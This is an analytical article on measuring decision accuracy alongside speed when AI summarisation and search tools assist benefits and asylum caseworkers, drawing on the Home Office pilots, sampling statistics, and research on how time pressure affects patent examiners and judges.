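# Measuring decision accuracy, not just speed, when AI assists caseworkers

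## Casework, AI assistance and how output is counted

Casework is the part of government that applies general rules to one person at a time. An official takes a claim for unemployment pay, asylum, food assistance or a tax refund, gathers the facts and works out what the law allows. Caseworkers are the officials and advisers who decide such claims or help to decide them, and those who issue the formal decision are usually called adjudicators. US government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). Roughly one American adult in eight drew unemployment benefits in 2020 (Ho, Martin and colleagues, *Evaluation as Due Process*, 2025).

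Agencies in the United States and Britain now give caseworkers AI tools that summarise files, find rules or draft questions. They mostly report the benefit as minutes saved per case or how fast they cleared a backlog. Neither figure measures whether the decisions were right. Agencies have to measure accuracy separately, which costs more and happens less often.

### One claim, from filing to appeal

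A care assistant in the United States who quits may file for unemployment insurance, a benefit that state agencies run under federal rules for people who lose work through no fault of their own. The assistant explains on the claim why and how the job ended. The agency then notifies the employer, who may give a different account, for instance that the assistant walked out for no reason.

An adjudicator has to settle two questions. One is whether the care home assistant earned enough in the "base period", typically the first four of the last five completed quarters. The answer depends on wage records, which can be wrong. If the care home treated the assistant as an independent contractor, the wages never reached the state's files, and the claim fails because those earnings are missing. Most states have a rule that lets more recent wages count instead. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), written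 for the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, cites a federal finding that only 39% of the people in those states whom agencies refused for insufficient wages got a decision under that rule.

The adjudicator must also establish why the job ended. A layoff that the employer does not dispute needs little more work, but a quit usually needs investigation. Our care assistant mentioned in passing that the home was short of staff and felt unsafe, and the adjudicator has to find out whether those worries amount to a reason the law accepts. This fact-finding can take weeks of questionnaires and phone calls, and the agency is responsible for it. The 2012 review handbook of the U.S. Department of Labor, which oversees the state programmes, requires adjudicators to obtain the material facts from the claimant, the employer and anyone else who holds them, such as a doctor or a union official,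 or to document a reasonable attempt. Each party gets at least two business days to reply.

Many mistakes start when caseworkers gather facts. Information goes missing from the file when nobody asks for it, when a question is confusing, or when the claimant doesn't return a form. Pennsylvania warns claimants that if they don't return the form, it will decide using only the information it has.

The next step is the determination, the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's term for the first written decision on eligibility. An adjudicator can misapply the law even with a complete set of facts. Some states accept personal reasons for quitting and others accept only work-related ones, so the same claim can succeed in one state and fail in another. When facts are missing, nobody can tell whether the adjudicator applied the law correctly, and reviewers who follow the federal handbook mark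 the application of the law "questionable". The written notice must state the deciding facts, the reasons, the legal result and the right to appeal, because claimants who don't know why the agency refused them can't judge whether to appeal.

Either side can appeal, which leads to a hearing before an administrative law judge. Appeals correct some errors, but they do so late and only for people who appeal. O'Rourke gives the example of a worker who eventually wins, but whose rent and electricity bill come due in the meantime.

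### What the AI does, and who decides

Summarising is the most familiar use of AI in casework. The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, uses a language model to turn interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, into short documents. A second tool searches the ministry's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries and summarises the relevant parts. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers the pilots of both tools. The search tool had reached every asylum decision-maker by November 2025, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister, Norris (2025). The summary tool went into operation on 27 April 2026.

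Tools that answer questions about the rules are older than language models. In 1989 the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, piloted an "expert system" that led its telephone staff through the questions to ask each taxpayer. Chatbots now do a similar job, often serving the public directly, and sometimes do it badly. Ho and colleagues note that New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers.

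AI can also draft text for caseworkers. In the system that Magesh and colleagues built for Colorado's labor department and tested in a randomised trial, one model lists topics to follow up, such as a point on which worker and employer disagree. The adjudicator picks from the list or types other instructions, and a second model writes the questions. The adjudicator then edits, deletes or adds questions before sending them. A model can draft a decision letter in much the same way.

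Error-flagging software reads a case and marks what looks wrong. The US Social Security Administration uses it on disability decisions. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake) reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in it for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps). States are interested because most of those whose SNAP payment error rate reaches 6% will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves. The national rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62%. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) covers the reporting of journalist Rebecca Plevin, who sees risks in automating the search for mistakes that are often accidental.

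All of these tools formally leave the decision to a person, but some others go further. Nevada has been developing a system that reads the transcript and evidence from an appeal hearing and recommends an outcome for a human referee to review. During the pandemic, Wisconsin used a model trained on old claims to score stuck claims. The agency let the model release payment on some of them without a person's approval and sent possible refusals to staff, who made the decision on every denial.

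Keeping caseworkers formally responsible for decisions is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The immigration-law service EIN reports a legal opinion stressing that the two British asylum tools both "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". A caseworker who starts from a summary starts from material that a person or a tool has already selected. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, gave Parliament the ministry's reply that the tools cannot decide a claim and that decision-makers must still read all the evidence. Whether they do so under a heavy caseload is an empirical question, so the unit worth measuring is the human-AI team, meaning a person deciding with the AI output in view.

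Such a team can fail by following AI output that is wrong (over-reliance) or by rejecting output that is right (under-reliance). Ho and colleagues discuss over-reliance as automation bias, its common name, and quote a former Labor Department official who was uneasy about a system where "a robot's just handed you a recommendation" and the backlog is pressing. Their example of distrust comes from Connecticut, where a software robot prepared SNAP renewals for staff. Officials thought poor training had left workers suspicious of the robot, and the workers duplicated its work. The average number of days to a decision went up.

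### Speed, and the different ways to be wrong

Agencies measure output by speed and accuracy. The speed measures are throughput (the number of cases finished per worker or per unit of time), time per case, and the share of claims settled by a deadline. The accuracy measure is the error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong under a stated standard.

US unemployment insurance measures both speed and decision quality. The Labor Department expects states to make 87% of first payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on the state. Reviewers also score a random selection of decisions each quarter, and 75% of those must pass. An agency can be fast and still inaccurate. Michigan's unemployment agency made 89% of first payments within 21 days in 2025, according to Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*, yet about 21% of its payments were incorrect.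 The federal target is 10%, according to the Michigan Business Network. The 21% includes more than adjudicators' errors. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* counts overpayments whatever their cause, including fraud by the claimant, and the agency's own share is a separate figure.

The word "error" also covers several failures, which affect different people. If the care assistant qualified and the agency refuses, that is a wrongful denial. If the assistant did not qualify and the agency pays, that is a wrongful grant, and the cost falls first on public funds, though the agency may later demand the money back. The agency may also be right to pay but get the weekly amount wrong. And it may reach the right outcome by bad reasoning, for example by refusing someone who does not qualify but citing the wrong ground or skipping a required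 step.

That last category can be very large. O'Rourke found that 97% of California's refusals on wages in 2023 contained an error, but only about 26% were wrongful denials. In most of the rest, the agency had mishandled the rule on more recent wages, but the claimant would have lost anyway. Both figures are needed to show that the agency broke its own procedure in nearly every case but wrongly denied benefits in only about a quarter of them. Nationally, between 9% and 19% of all unemployment denials over the past ten years were improper.

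SNAP statistics can be misread in the same way. The federal measure for denials combines inaccurate decisions with procedurally faulty ones, and it rose from 34% in 2019 to 45% in 2023. Magesh and colleagues describe 44% of SNAP denials as "incorrect". If that figure rests on the same measure, it does not mean that 44% of the people refused were entitled to food assistance. States will pay for a high payment error rate, which covers only overpayments and underpayments, but face no penalty for a high denial error rate. A state could therefore respond to its new AI flags by demanding more documents from everyone, which would lower its payment error rate but turn away more people who qualify.

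Speed still matters, because a correct decision also fails the claimant if it arrives after an eviction. Ho and colleagues report that early in the pandemic about 10% of new unemployment applicants, some 250,000 people, waited more than 70 days for their first payment. As of 2017, injured veterans who appealed a disability decision were waiting five to seven years, and Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 7% of them died while waiting. The U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook 301* (2005) requires an investigation complete enough for reasonable assurance that the decision is lawful, but not "so exhaustive and time-consuming as unduly to delay the payment of benefits". Slower decisions are not necessarily more accurate. When claims surged in 2020, the share of first payments made within three weeks fell from roughly 90% to nearly 50%, and the share of decisions that passed the quality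 review fell from over 80% to below 60%.

### Estimating an error rate from a sample

Agencies can easily time every case because their computer systems already hold the dates. To find out whether a decision was right, someone has to review it, often with new interviews. Agencies therefore check a few hundred decisions and infer how accurate the rest are, which works only if they choose the cases properly.

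A random sample is a set of cases chosen by chance with known probabilities. Appealed cases are not a substitute, because they leave out people who gave up, and neither are cases that a supervisor happened to find worrying. The Labor Department's accuracy programme draws random samples of payments and denials in every state each week, has investigators reconstruct each claim from verified information, and weights the results to represent all cases.

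Chance still leaves some uncertainty. Suppose reviewers check 600 randomly chosen decisions and find 60 wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 60 divided by 600, or 10%. A different 600 might have contained 52 wrong decisions, or 67. The confidence interval expresses this spread as a range of true error rates compatible with the sample. For a simple random sample the usual approximation to the 95% margin is

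1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the error rate in the sample and n the number of cases. Here that gives 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 600), which is 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. The true rate plausibly lies between 7.6% and 12.4%. If an agency repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals it built this way would contain the true rate. Precision is expensive: to halve the margin, reviewers need four times as many cases, so 2,400 decisions for plus or minus 1.2 points. The margin covers only the luck of the draw. If the reviewers themselves misjudge cases, a bigger sample repeats their mistakes more precisely.

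Real margins are often wider than this. A specimen report from the U.S. Department of Labor, for an invented state labelled ZZ, gives an improper denial rate of 11.55% for denials based on wages, plus or minus 5.95 points, from 128 completed cases. The true rate could be under 6% or over 17%. With samples of that size, a state whose measured rate fell from 12% to 9% may not have improved.

The same arithmetic applies to the British asylum pilots. Decision-makers with the summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, and those with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. The Home Office checked a sample of decisions from each group, found that similar proportions passed, and concluded that the tools had made no apparent difference to quality. Reviewers also traced none of the failed decisions in the summary pilot to the tool, which is some evidence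 that it did not cause errors. But the Home Office did not state how many decisions they checked or give a confidence interval. If they had checked 50 from each group and found five wrong in each, the true error rates could still plausibly differ by ten percentage points in either direction.

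## How time savings can hide worse decisions

The British pilots looked at quality as well as time, but many claims about AI in government rest on output alone, even when the people making them want better measures. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Sidhu and Merluzzi, 2026) argues that states should judge AI by results such as faster approvals and fewer wrongful denials. Its example of success is Wisconsin's licensing department, which used AI to shorten waits and issued 35% more occupational licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period. Shorter waits help applicants, such as a nurse who can start work three weeks sooner. But the 35% figure counts only licences issued, and that count would also rise if the department had begun approving people it should have refused.

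### Where the saved minutes come from

A caseworker reads the evidence, looks up the rules, writes the decision and checks it against the file. A tool that shortens the typing should not reduce accuracy. But if the caseworker saves time by skipping the check, mistakes it used to catch will go out in the decision letter, and a time log will not distinguish this saving from time saved on typing.

The British summary tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes in reviewing the interview transcript. The Home Office puts the saving at 32%, so the review fell from roughly 72 minutes to 49. Ministers say that caseworkers still read every document, but the blog post *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. Caseworkers may instead be reading the full transcript faster, since pilot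 users told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory of the claim, and people who already know what a document is about tend to read it faster. A time log can't distinguish these explanations, but a test could, by giving caseworkers a summary that leaves out an important fact and counting how many of them find it in the transcript.

Output also rises when caseworkers do the easy cases first. Suppose easy claims take half an hour and hard ones an hour and a half. A caseworker who does four of each finishes eight cases in an eight-hour day. Another who does ten easy claims and two hard ones finishes 12 in the same time, which is 50% more without working any faster, but leaves more hard claims waiting. The overall error rate can even improve while the work gets worse. If the first caseworker gets 5% of easy claims and 25% of hard ones wrong, the average is 15%. If the second gets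 8% and 30% wrong, the average is under 12% because most of the claims were easy. A comparison between staff with and without AI therefore means little unless both groups had a similar mix of cases.

Evaluators can also overstate a tool's benefit by leaving its failures out of the count. Suppose a tool saves 30 minutes on 91 of every 100 cases, but on the other nine it produces useless output that the caseworker spends 20 minutes on before giving up. The average saving is 25.5 minutes, but an evaluation that discards the nine cases would report 30. The effect on accuracy may be more serious, because a busy caseworker in live use may rely on bad output that someone would have found and removed in a trial.

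Reported time savings also depend on who measures them. People who log their own time round it, forget interruptions and may want a tool they like to succeed. An overstated saving starts to damage decisions once managers plan around it. If they raise the daily target because a tool supposedly frees two hours, and it frees only one, caseworkers have to take the other hour from elsewhere in their work.

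### Errors that come back as work

A claimant whom the agency wrongly refuses may appeal or claim again, creating work months later, often for a different team with its own budget. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by Britain's chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports several signs of this in a system that had put clearing its backlog first. Nearly 18% of asylum interviews completed between October 2024 and June 2025 needed a further interview, compared with 2.1% at the 2021 inspection, when interviews had no time limit. One Home Office unit reviews a limited number of refusals before they reach a tribunal, and 74% of those it withdrew in 2024 were wrong or partly flawed.

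Since a change of computer system, the Home Office had also been unable to tell its decision-making units how appeals ended. A unit could record a refusal as finished work and never learn that a judge had overturned it. The findings show how an agency can remain unaware of its own errors, but Tuckett did not attribute any of this to AI or measure how many appeals succeeded because the first decision was poor.

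A small example shows how much time these errors can take up. A caseworker makes 10 decisions in eight hours and gets 10% of them wrong. Someone later spends four hours correcting each wrong decision, which involves reopening the file, answering the appeal and deciding again. With an AI tool, the same caseworker makes 13 decisions in eight hours but gets 20% of them wrong.

| | Without AI | With AI, 20% wrong | With AI, 14.6% wrong |
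|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in 8 hours | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong decisions | 1 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Hours spent putting errors right | 4 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Total hours, including corrections | 12 | 18.4 | 15.6 |
| Total hours per finished case | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

A manager who counts only caseworkers' time will report the 30% rise in throughput. But the agency now spends about 1.4 hours on each finished case, up from 1.2, and the appeals team works the extra hours.

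The last column gives the break-even point, the error rate at which the tool neither saves nor costs time overall. It follows from a short formula:

break-even error rate = old error rate + (minutes saved per case ÷ minutes to put one error right)

Here the caseworker's time per decision falls from 48 minutes to about 37, and each error takes 240 minutes to correct. Dividing the 11 minutes saved by 240 gives a little under five percentage points, so the 30% gain in throughput disappears if the error rate rises from 10% to about 15%. This break-even rate would be about 12% if each error took eight hours to correct, and about 19% if it took two.

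The formula counts only errors that come back to the agency, and many never do. If half of the people wrongly refused give up, the average error takes up two hours of staff time instead of four, and the tool looks better because people went without money they were owed. Wrongful grants come back even less often, because people rarely appeal decisions to pay them. An agency can use the break-even rate to check whether a tool saves staff time, but not to decide how many wrong decisions are acceptable.

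### The 2024 asylum pilots

The Home Office tested the summary tool in two eight-week phases, in May and June 2024 and in September and October 2024. In the first phase, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The policy search pilot ran from October to December, with 50 people using the tool and 30 in the comparison group. Each pilot took place in two decision-making units, which the Home Office chose because they were available. Its published note does not mention random assignment to groups.

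Participants logged their own cases, 334 with the summary tool and 95 without it, and 270 with the search tool and 214 without it. Of the 37 minutes the search tool saved, about 12 came before the interview and 25 while caseworkers wrote the decision. In the search tool pilot, the cases handled with and without the tool had a similar spread of nationalities and grounds for asylum, which makes it less likely that one group had easier cases.

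The summary pilot is harder to interpret, because technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went through the ordinary process. The pilot's finding on decision quality therefore applies to the tool combined with an expert check on every summary. The 23-minute figure also leaves out the specialists' time, because it compares how long decision-makers took.

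Removing those cases may also have skewed the comparison. If long or confused interviews tend to produce bad summaries, the group with the tool lost some of its hardest cases while the comparison group kept all of its hardest cases. Nobody outside the Home Office can check this. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against using AI in immigration decisions, points out in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that the distribution of the bad summaries by nationality, language or complexity remains unknown.

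### How large a drop in quality could the pilots have missed?

The Home Office based its finding of similar quality on a "dip sample" of decisions that reviewers scored in Calibre, its quality-checking system. The finding concerns the share of decisions "sustained", a term the Home Office's note does not define. The sample can't have been larger than the number of cases logged, so the most generous assumption is that reviewers checked all 334 and all 95.

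The margin on a difference between two groups combines the uncertainty in both. Tuckett's figures put the share of routinely sampled decisions that were satisfactory at 51% in 2024/25, the year of the pilots. Taking 50% for simplicity, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 334 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 95) = 0.114

or about 11 percentage points either way. Had the two groups scored exactly the same, the data would still have been compatible with a tool that raised the share of unsatisfactory decisions from 49% to 60%. They would have been equally compatible with one that cut it to 38%. The small comparison group is mostly to blame. Even a thousand cases with the tool, set against the same 95 without it, would leave a margin above ten points. For the search tool, with its more even groups, the same sum gives about nine points.

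Reviewers may have meant something narrower by "sustained". Calibre scores run from 1 to 5, and only 7% of decisions in 2024/25 got the worst score, which usually means the outcome was probably wrong. Another 42% were unsatisfactory, but reviewers thought the outcome was correct. If "sustained" meant avoiding the worst score, the margin would shrink to roughly six points, which would still allow the share of probably wrong outcomes to nearly double.

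These margins are also too narrow because they treat every case as independent. Fifteen people at a time produced the 95 comparison cases, so one careless or unusually thorough colleague would affect many results at once. There is also some doubt about Calibre itself. Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office calculated 62% for the same period, and the two figures could not be reconciled.

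Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence of no harm, and it doesn't settle whether the summary tool saves time overall. If every unsatisfactory decision took four hours to redo, a rise of about ten percentage points in unsatisfactory decisions would cancel the tool's 23-minute saving, which is just under 10% of four hours. The pilot could not have excluded a rise of that size. The search tool's 37-minute saving is more secure, since on the same assumption cancelling it would take a 15-point rise. The four-hour figure is hypothetical, and the Home Office has not published what a bad decision costs it.

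The Home Office's note is more careful than the publicity that followed it. In it, the Home Office warns that the pilots were small, that the units were not representative, that all of its methods relied on self-reporting, and that the numbers were too small to test for different outcomes across all groups of claimants. It recommends monitoring during any rollout and a full evaluation afterwards. To look for over-reliance, the Home Office interviewed users, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people who rely on a tool without noticing would give the same answer.

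There is still a reasonable case for the tools. Long transcripts are mentally taxing for decision-makers, and tired readers miss things too. New staff in particular struggle to find the right country information. About half of decisions were failing routine checks in a year when only the pilot groups had either tool, so summaries that are sometimes wrong could still improve the process. On the day the evaluation appeared, the asylum minister, Angela Eagle, made a simpler argument, telling a radio station that the tools would bring "significant increases in productivity".

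Campbell complains in *The Home Office's new "ChatGPT-style" LLM tool is riddled with mistakes* that that briefing left out the 9% of summaries that specialists had thrown away. Campbell works for Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and fairness, and gives the Home Office some credit for running trials and publishing the results. Open Rights Group adds that checking AI output creates work, and that errors could push cases into appeals and the courts. The summary tool's design supports the point about checking. The designers kept the pilot technically simple by not showing where in the transcript each fact came from, and some users said this was why they saved little time.

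The critics' figures also need careful reading. The 9% is a failure rate for summaries, and a caseworker who reads the transcript can reach a sound decision despite a bad summary. Critics and ministers both repeat that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but this figure appears to come from a survey with 26 replies, in which case it describes six people.

### From pilot to live use

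The Home Office gave the search tool to all its asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summary tool followed in April 2026. On 10 April, 17 days before the second launch, an MP asked for the tools' error rates. Norris, then the responsible minister, replied with the 2024 pilot figures and said the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods. Asked how the ministry would keep bad summaries from caseworkers, Norris pointed to an inbox for reporting faults and to routine quality checks, in which reviewers are asked whether the caseworker considered all the documents. A reviewer could answer yes without opening the summary. Norris said further evaluations would come "in due course".

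Most of what is known about live performance comes from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which Open Rights Group published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation with two MPs. Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. The Electronic Immigration Network, in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, reports that 22% failed the first assessment and that 30 of the 56 summaries examined at a second stage also failed. If specialists drew the 203 at random, the 95% confidence interval around 22% runs from roughly 16% to 28%, clearly above the pilot's 9%. Counting only the 30 that failed at the second stage gives a failure rate of 15%, with an interval from about 10% to 20%.

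The pilot and the live test used different criteria, which may explain some of the gap between their failure rates. According to the Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary now fails if it is not useful for getting oriented in the case or scores badly on factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score there cannot fail it. In the pilot, missing information was grounds for removal. The failure rate therefore rose even though the live test is more lenient about omissions. Caseworkers are also less likely to notice omissions than other faults, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

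Open Rights Group objects that the Home Office checked just 0.3% of summaries. That percentage relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. It is also the weaker part of the complaint, because the precision of a random sample depends on the number of cases in it and hardly at all on their share of the total. Two hundred summaries give a usable estimate of the overall failure rate whether the tool produced 7,000 or 70,000, but they are far too few to show whether it does worse on, say, interviews through a particular interpreter or claims from one country. The larger difference from the pilot is that specialists screened every summary in 2024 and removed the failures, whereas today a summary normally reaches the caseworker unchecked.

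In April ministers said that specialists were still testing the search tool, but by August a new minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that the testing had stopped. Tuckett's inspectors had found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". Of the 137 decision-makers who gave a view in the inspectors' survey in the summer of 2025, 40% agreed that the AI tools they had used helped their productivity and 28% disagreed, a much less favourable result than the pilot's 37 minutes would suggest. The faults inbox is not a substitute for testing. It received seven reports about the summary tool in four months, which probably reflects how often busy people write to an inbox more than the quality of the summaries.

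Faster reading hasn't obviously produced more decisions either. Open Rights Group calculated that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. The tools may have nothing to do with this, since the backlog had already shrunk, leaving fewer cases to decide, and staffing and priorities change from year to year. But saving minutes on one task evidently doesn't always lead to more finished cases.

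Decision quality has become harder to track over the same period. The Home Office cut its target for routine checks from 3.5% of decisions to 2%, though it also began checking 2% of interviews. Norris told Parliament in February 2026 that the department had delayed the 2024/25 quality figures while it reviewed its methods and thresholds. It has since resumed publication using a different method, according to the blog post *A quick one from me on the stats*. Because the way quality is measured changed during the rollout, any before-and-after comparison is unreliable.

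Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The Home Office has declined an audit for now, saying the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". It has published no comparison of decisions made with and without them since the 2024 pilots, and one is now harder to run because every asylum caseworker has both tools, which leaves no group working without them. Some staff were also using AI that the Home Office had not approved. In Tuckett's survey, 15% of the decision-makers had used some other AI tool, and inspectors found signs of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters.

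## What speed targets do to accuracy

Agencies set speed targets long before they had AI, and economists and lawyers have studied what happens to decisions when officials get less time. Some of this evidence is much stronger than anything from the asylum pilots, because administrative accidents gave similar officials different amounts of time. It also bears directly on AI, because an agency that buys a time-saving tool will want the saved time to produce more finished cases, and the simplest way to get them is to raise the target.

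### Too little time, or too little reason to be careful

A speed target can lower accuracy by leaving an official too little time to do the work properly. It can also make careful work unrewarding even when there is time for it.

People tend to make more mistakes when they work faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Accuracy rises steeply over the first minutes that someone spends on a case and then levels off, because the later minutes mostly go on rechecking things that were already right. Suppose a caseworker gets 25% of claims wrong at 20 minutes each, 15% at 40 minutes, 10% at an hour and 7.5% at 80 minutes. Cutting 20 minutes per claim adds 2.5 percentage points to the error rate if the caseworker was spending 80 minutes, but 10 points if they were spending 40. The same target can therefore do much more damage in one office than in another.

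A good AI tool shifts the whole curve of accuracy against time. If a caseworker now reaches in 60 minutes the accuracy that used to take 80, managers can cut the time allowance by 20 minutes without raising the error rate. But if they cut it by 40, perhaps because a pilot overstated the time saved, the error rate rises from 7.5% to 10% even though the tool works.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the second effect in 1991. In their model a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. In casework terms, the worker puts *s* hours into finishing cases and *c* hours into getting them right, tires according to the total, and earns a bonus *b* for each hour of output:

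worker's gain = b × s − cost of effort (s + c)

Moving an hour from care to output leaves the worker just as tired and earns the bonus, *b*, so even a small bonus draws all the effort into output. With no bonus, the worker gains nothing by neglecting care and will divide the time as the employer asks. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does best to pay a flat salary, even if the other task is easy to reward. This result assumes that both kinds of effort are equally tiring and that the worker doesn't mind being wrong. Most adjudicators do mind, which weakens the bonus's effect but doesn't remove it. A target has the same effect as a bonus if missing it puts someone's job at risk.

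*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) cites this model alongside a warning from Richard Posner, a US appeals judge, about courts that keep lists of the judges slowest to finish their opinions. Posner thought the lists would make judges speed up, and that the result might be "a considerable deterioration in the quality of their decisions".

### Patent examiners whose hours shrink

The strongest evidence on time limits comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners get fewer hours per application with each promotion. An examiner of compound tools gets 19.7 hours at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay scale, and 10.2 hours at GS-14. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4.

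Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.16 million applications and compared each examiner with the same person at other grades. That comparison rules out the explanation that the people who reach senior grades were always more lenient. Supervisors also assign applications within each technical group more or less at random, so senior examiners were not simply receiving better inventions.

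The share of applications that examiners granted rose with every promotion. The average grant rate was 68%. Examiners at GS-14, who had half as much time as those at GS-7, had a grant rate 18.6 percentage points higher, or 10.3 points higher once the analysis separated out years of experience. These are large differences, but smaller cuts in time are closer to what an agency might try. A single promotion typically removes 10 to 15% of the hours, and on the more cautious estimate each one raised the grant rate by one to three points.

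Examiners erred towards granting patents because the law requires them to grant one unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse. The reason that takes the most work to establish is that the invention would have been obvious to a specialist, which may require piecing together several earlier documents. When examiners had less time, obviousness made up a smaller share of their objections. Time pressure probably also pushes other officials towards whichever outcome takes less work to justify, though that outcome differs between agencies.

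Granting more patents would not be a problem if the extra ones were sound. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman examined 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices had approved 44% of them. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to have been approved by both offices than those the same examiners granted at GS-7, with a confidence interval from roughly three points to 11. Foreign approval is an imperfect reference standard, but the drop suggests that the additional patents were worse than average.

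Senior examiners also work with less supervision, which could explain some of their leniency. But grant rates had already risen across the lower grades, where the formal supervision rules don't change. Grant rates also jumped at each promotion and then fell gradually while the examiner stayed at that grade, which suggests that examiners were learning to cope with less time per application. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner.

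### Judges with more cases, and with fewer

In February 2002 the US Attorney General promised to clear about 56,000 cases waiting at the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the decisions of immigration judges. The board soon let single members uphold most decisions without giving reasons, and its output doubled almost at once. It upheld more deportations, over half of them in unexplained orders. A much larger share of people then appealed to the federal courts. Most of the extra cases went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Their caseloads rose by more than 40%.

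Huang used this surge as a natural experiment. Because the immigration cases had changed, Huang looked at ordinary civil appeals, which had nothing to do with the board. Three years into the surge, the two courts' reversal rates in these appeals had fallen by about four percentage points, from around 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. Rates in the other regional courts stayed flat. The Second Circuit's reversals had also dropped a few years earlier, when five of its 13 seats were vacant, and recovered when new judges arrived.

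On these figures, roughly a third of the people who would have won a civil appeal lost because the court was busy. The figures don't show whether those people deserved to win. Huang accepts that an overstretched court may be wise to trust the trial judge, since a rushed reversal can introduce an error as well as correct one.

*Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure* had less clear results for the same two circuits, which adapted differently. The Second reversed fewer cases and took longer to decide, while judges in the Ninth wrote fewer dissents and coped better overall. An agency that tracks only one sign of quality could miss a shortcut that shows up in another.

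Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes*, tested whether courts overturn more decisions after a legislature gives them more judges, using about 713,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts. Each added judgeship was associated with a 0.5-point rise in the reversal rate, with a confidence interval from -0.3 to 1.3. For a court that gained four judges, that interval runs from a drop of about one point to a rise of about five, so the result is compatible with no effect and with one as large as Huang's. Howell also reproduced Huang's estimates from Huang's own data but not from a second database, and attributes the failure to that database's coverage of unpublished opinions, which varies widely between courts. Huang's finding remains suggestive until someone settles the point with better records.

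The clearest evidence of what judges do with spare time comes from Israel. In 2012 the courts appointed six senior registrars to hear evening cases in two of six districts, which were chosen for the location of their buildings. Each civil judge's caseload there fell by an estimated 14%. Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, sampled 2,085 small claims from before and after the change and left out those the new registrars decided.

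| | Districts with extra staff, before | Districts with extra staff, after | Other districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided on the merits | 20% | 42% | 21% throughout |
| Cases in which the judge heard a witness | 55% | 67% | roughly unchanged |
| Claimant won in full | 9% | 26% | about 11% throughout |

With the extra time, the judges held fewer summary proceedings, wrote longer judgments and pushed fewer people into settlements. The length of proceedings did not change significantly. If the additional wins were deserved, claimants in busy courts had been losing money they were owed. But Engel and Weinshall measured only effort and outcomes, and had no independent check on who ought to have won. The changes are surprisingly large for a 14% cut in caseload and come from only two districts, so other courts may not see changes of the same size.

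### Quotas for Social Security and immigration judges

The US Social Security Administration employs judges to hear appeals from people who were denied disability benefits. In 2007 their chief judge told them to expect to issue between 500 and 700 "legally sufficient" decisions a year. *Shapiro v Social Security* (2015), a lawyer's blog post from California Social Security Attorney, estimates that a judge has perhaps 23 weeks a year for hearings, so meeting the target would take 22 to 30 cases in each of those weeks. The judge must also read the files, instruct the staff who write the decisions, and check and sign each one.

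The quality condition, "legally sufficient", has no number attached, unlike the quantity. A judge could meet it with a well-reasoned decision that was wrong because nobody had asked for a missing medical record. *Social Security Disability* (2021), a review by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, traced the target range to trend data and the views of some regional managers. The range hadn't changed by 2021, although case files had grown, and GAO recommended a process for reviewing it.

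Judges have reason to take the range seriously. FEDmanager's *Federal Circuit Holds Administrative Law Judges May be Removed Based on Productivity Statistics* describes a case in which the agency removed Mark Shapiro, a New York judge who had built up "a tremendous backlog". Managers had tried counselling him and had even drafted decisions for him to sign. The appeals court held that productivity figures could justify the removal.

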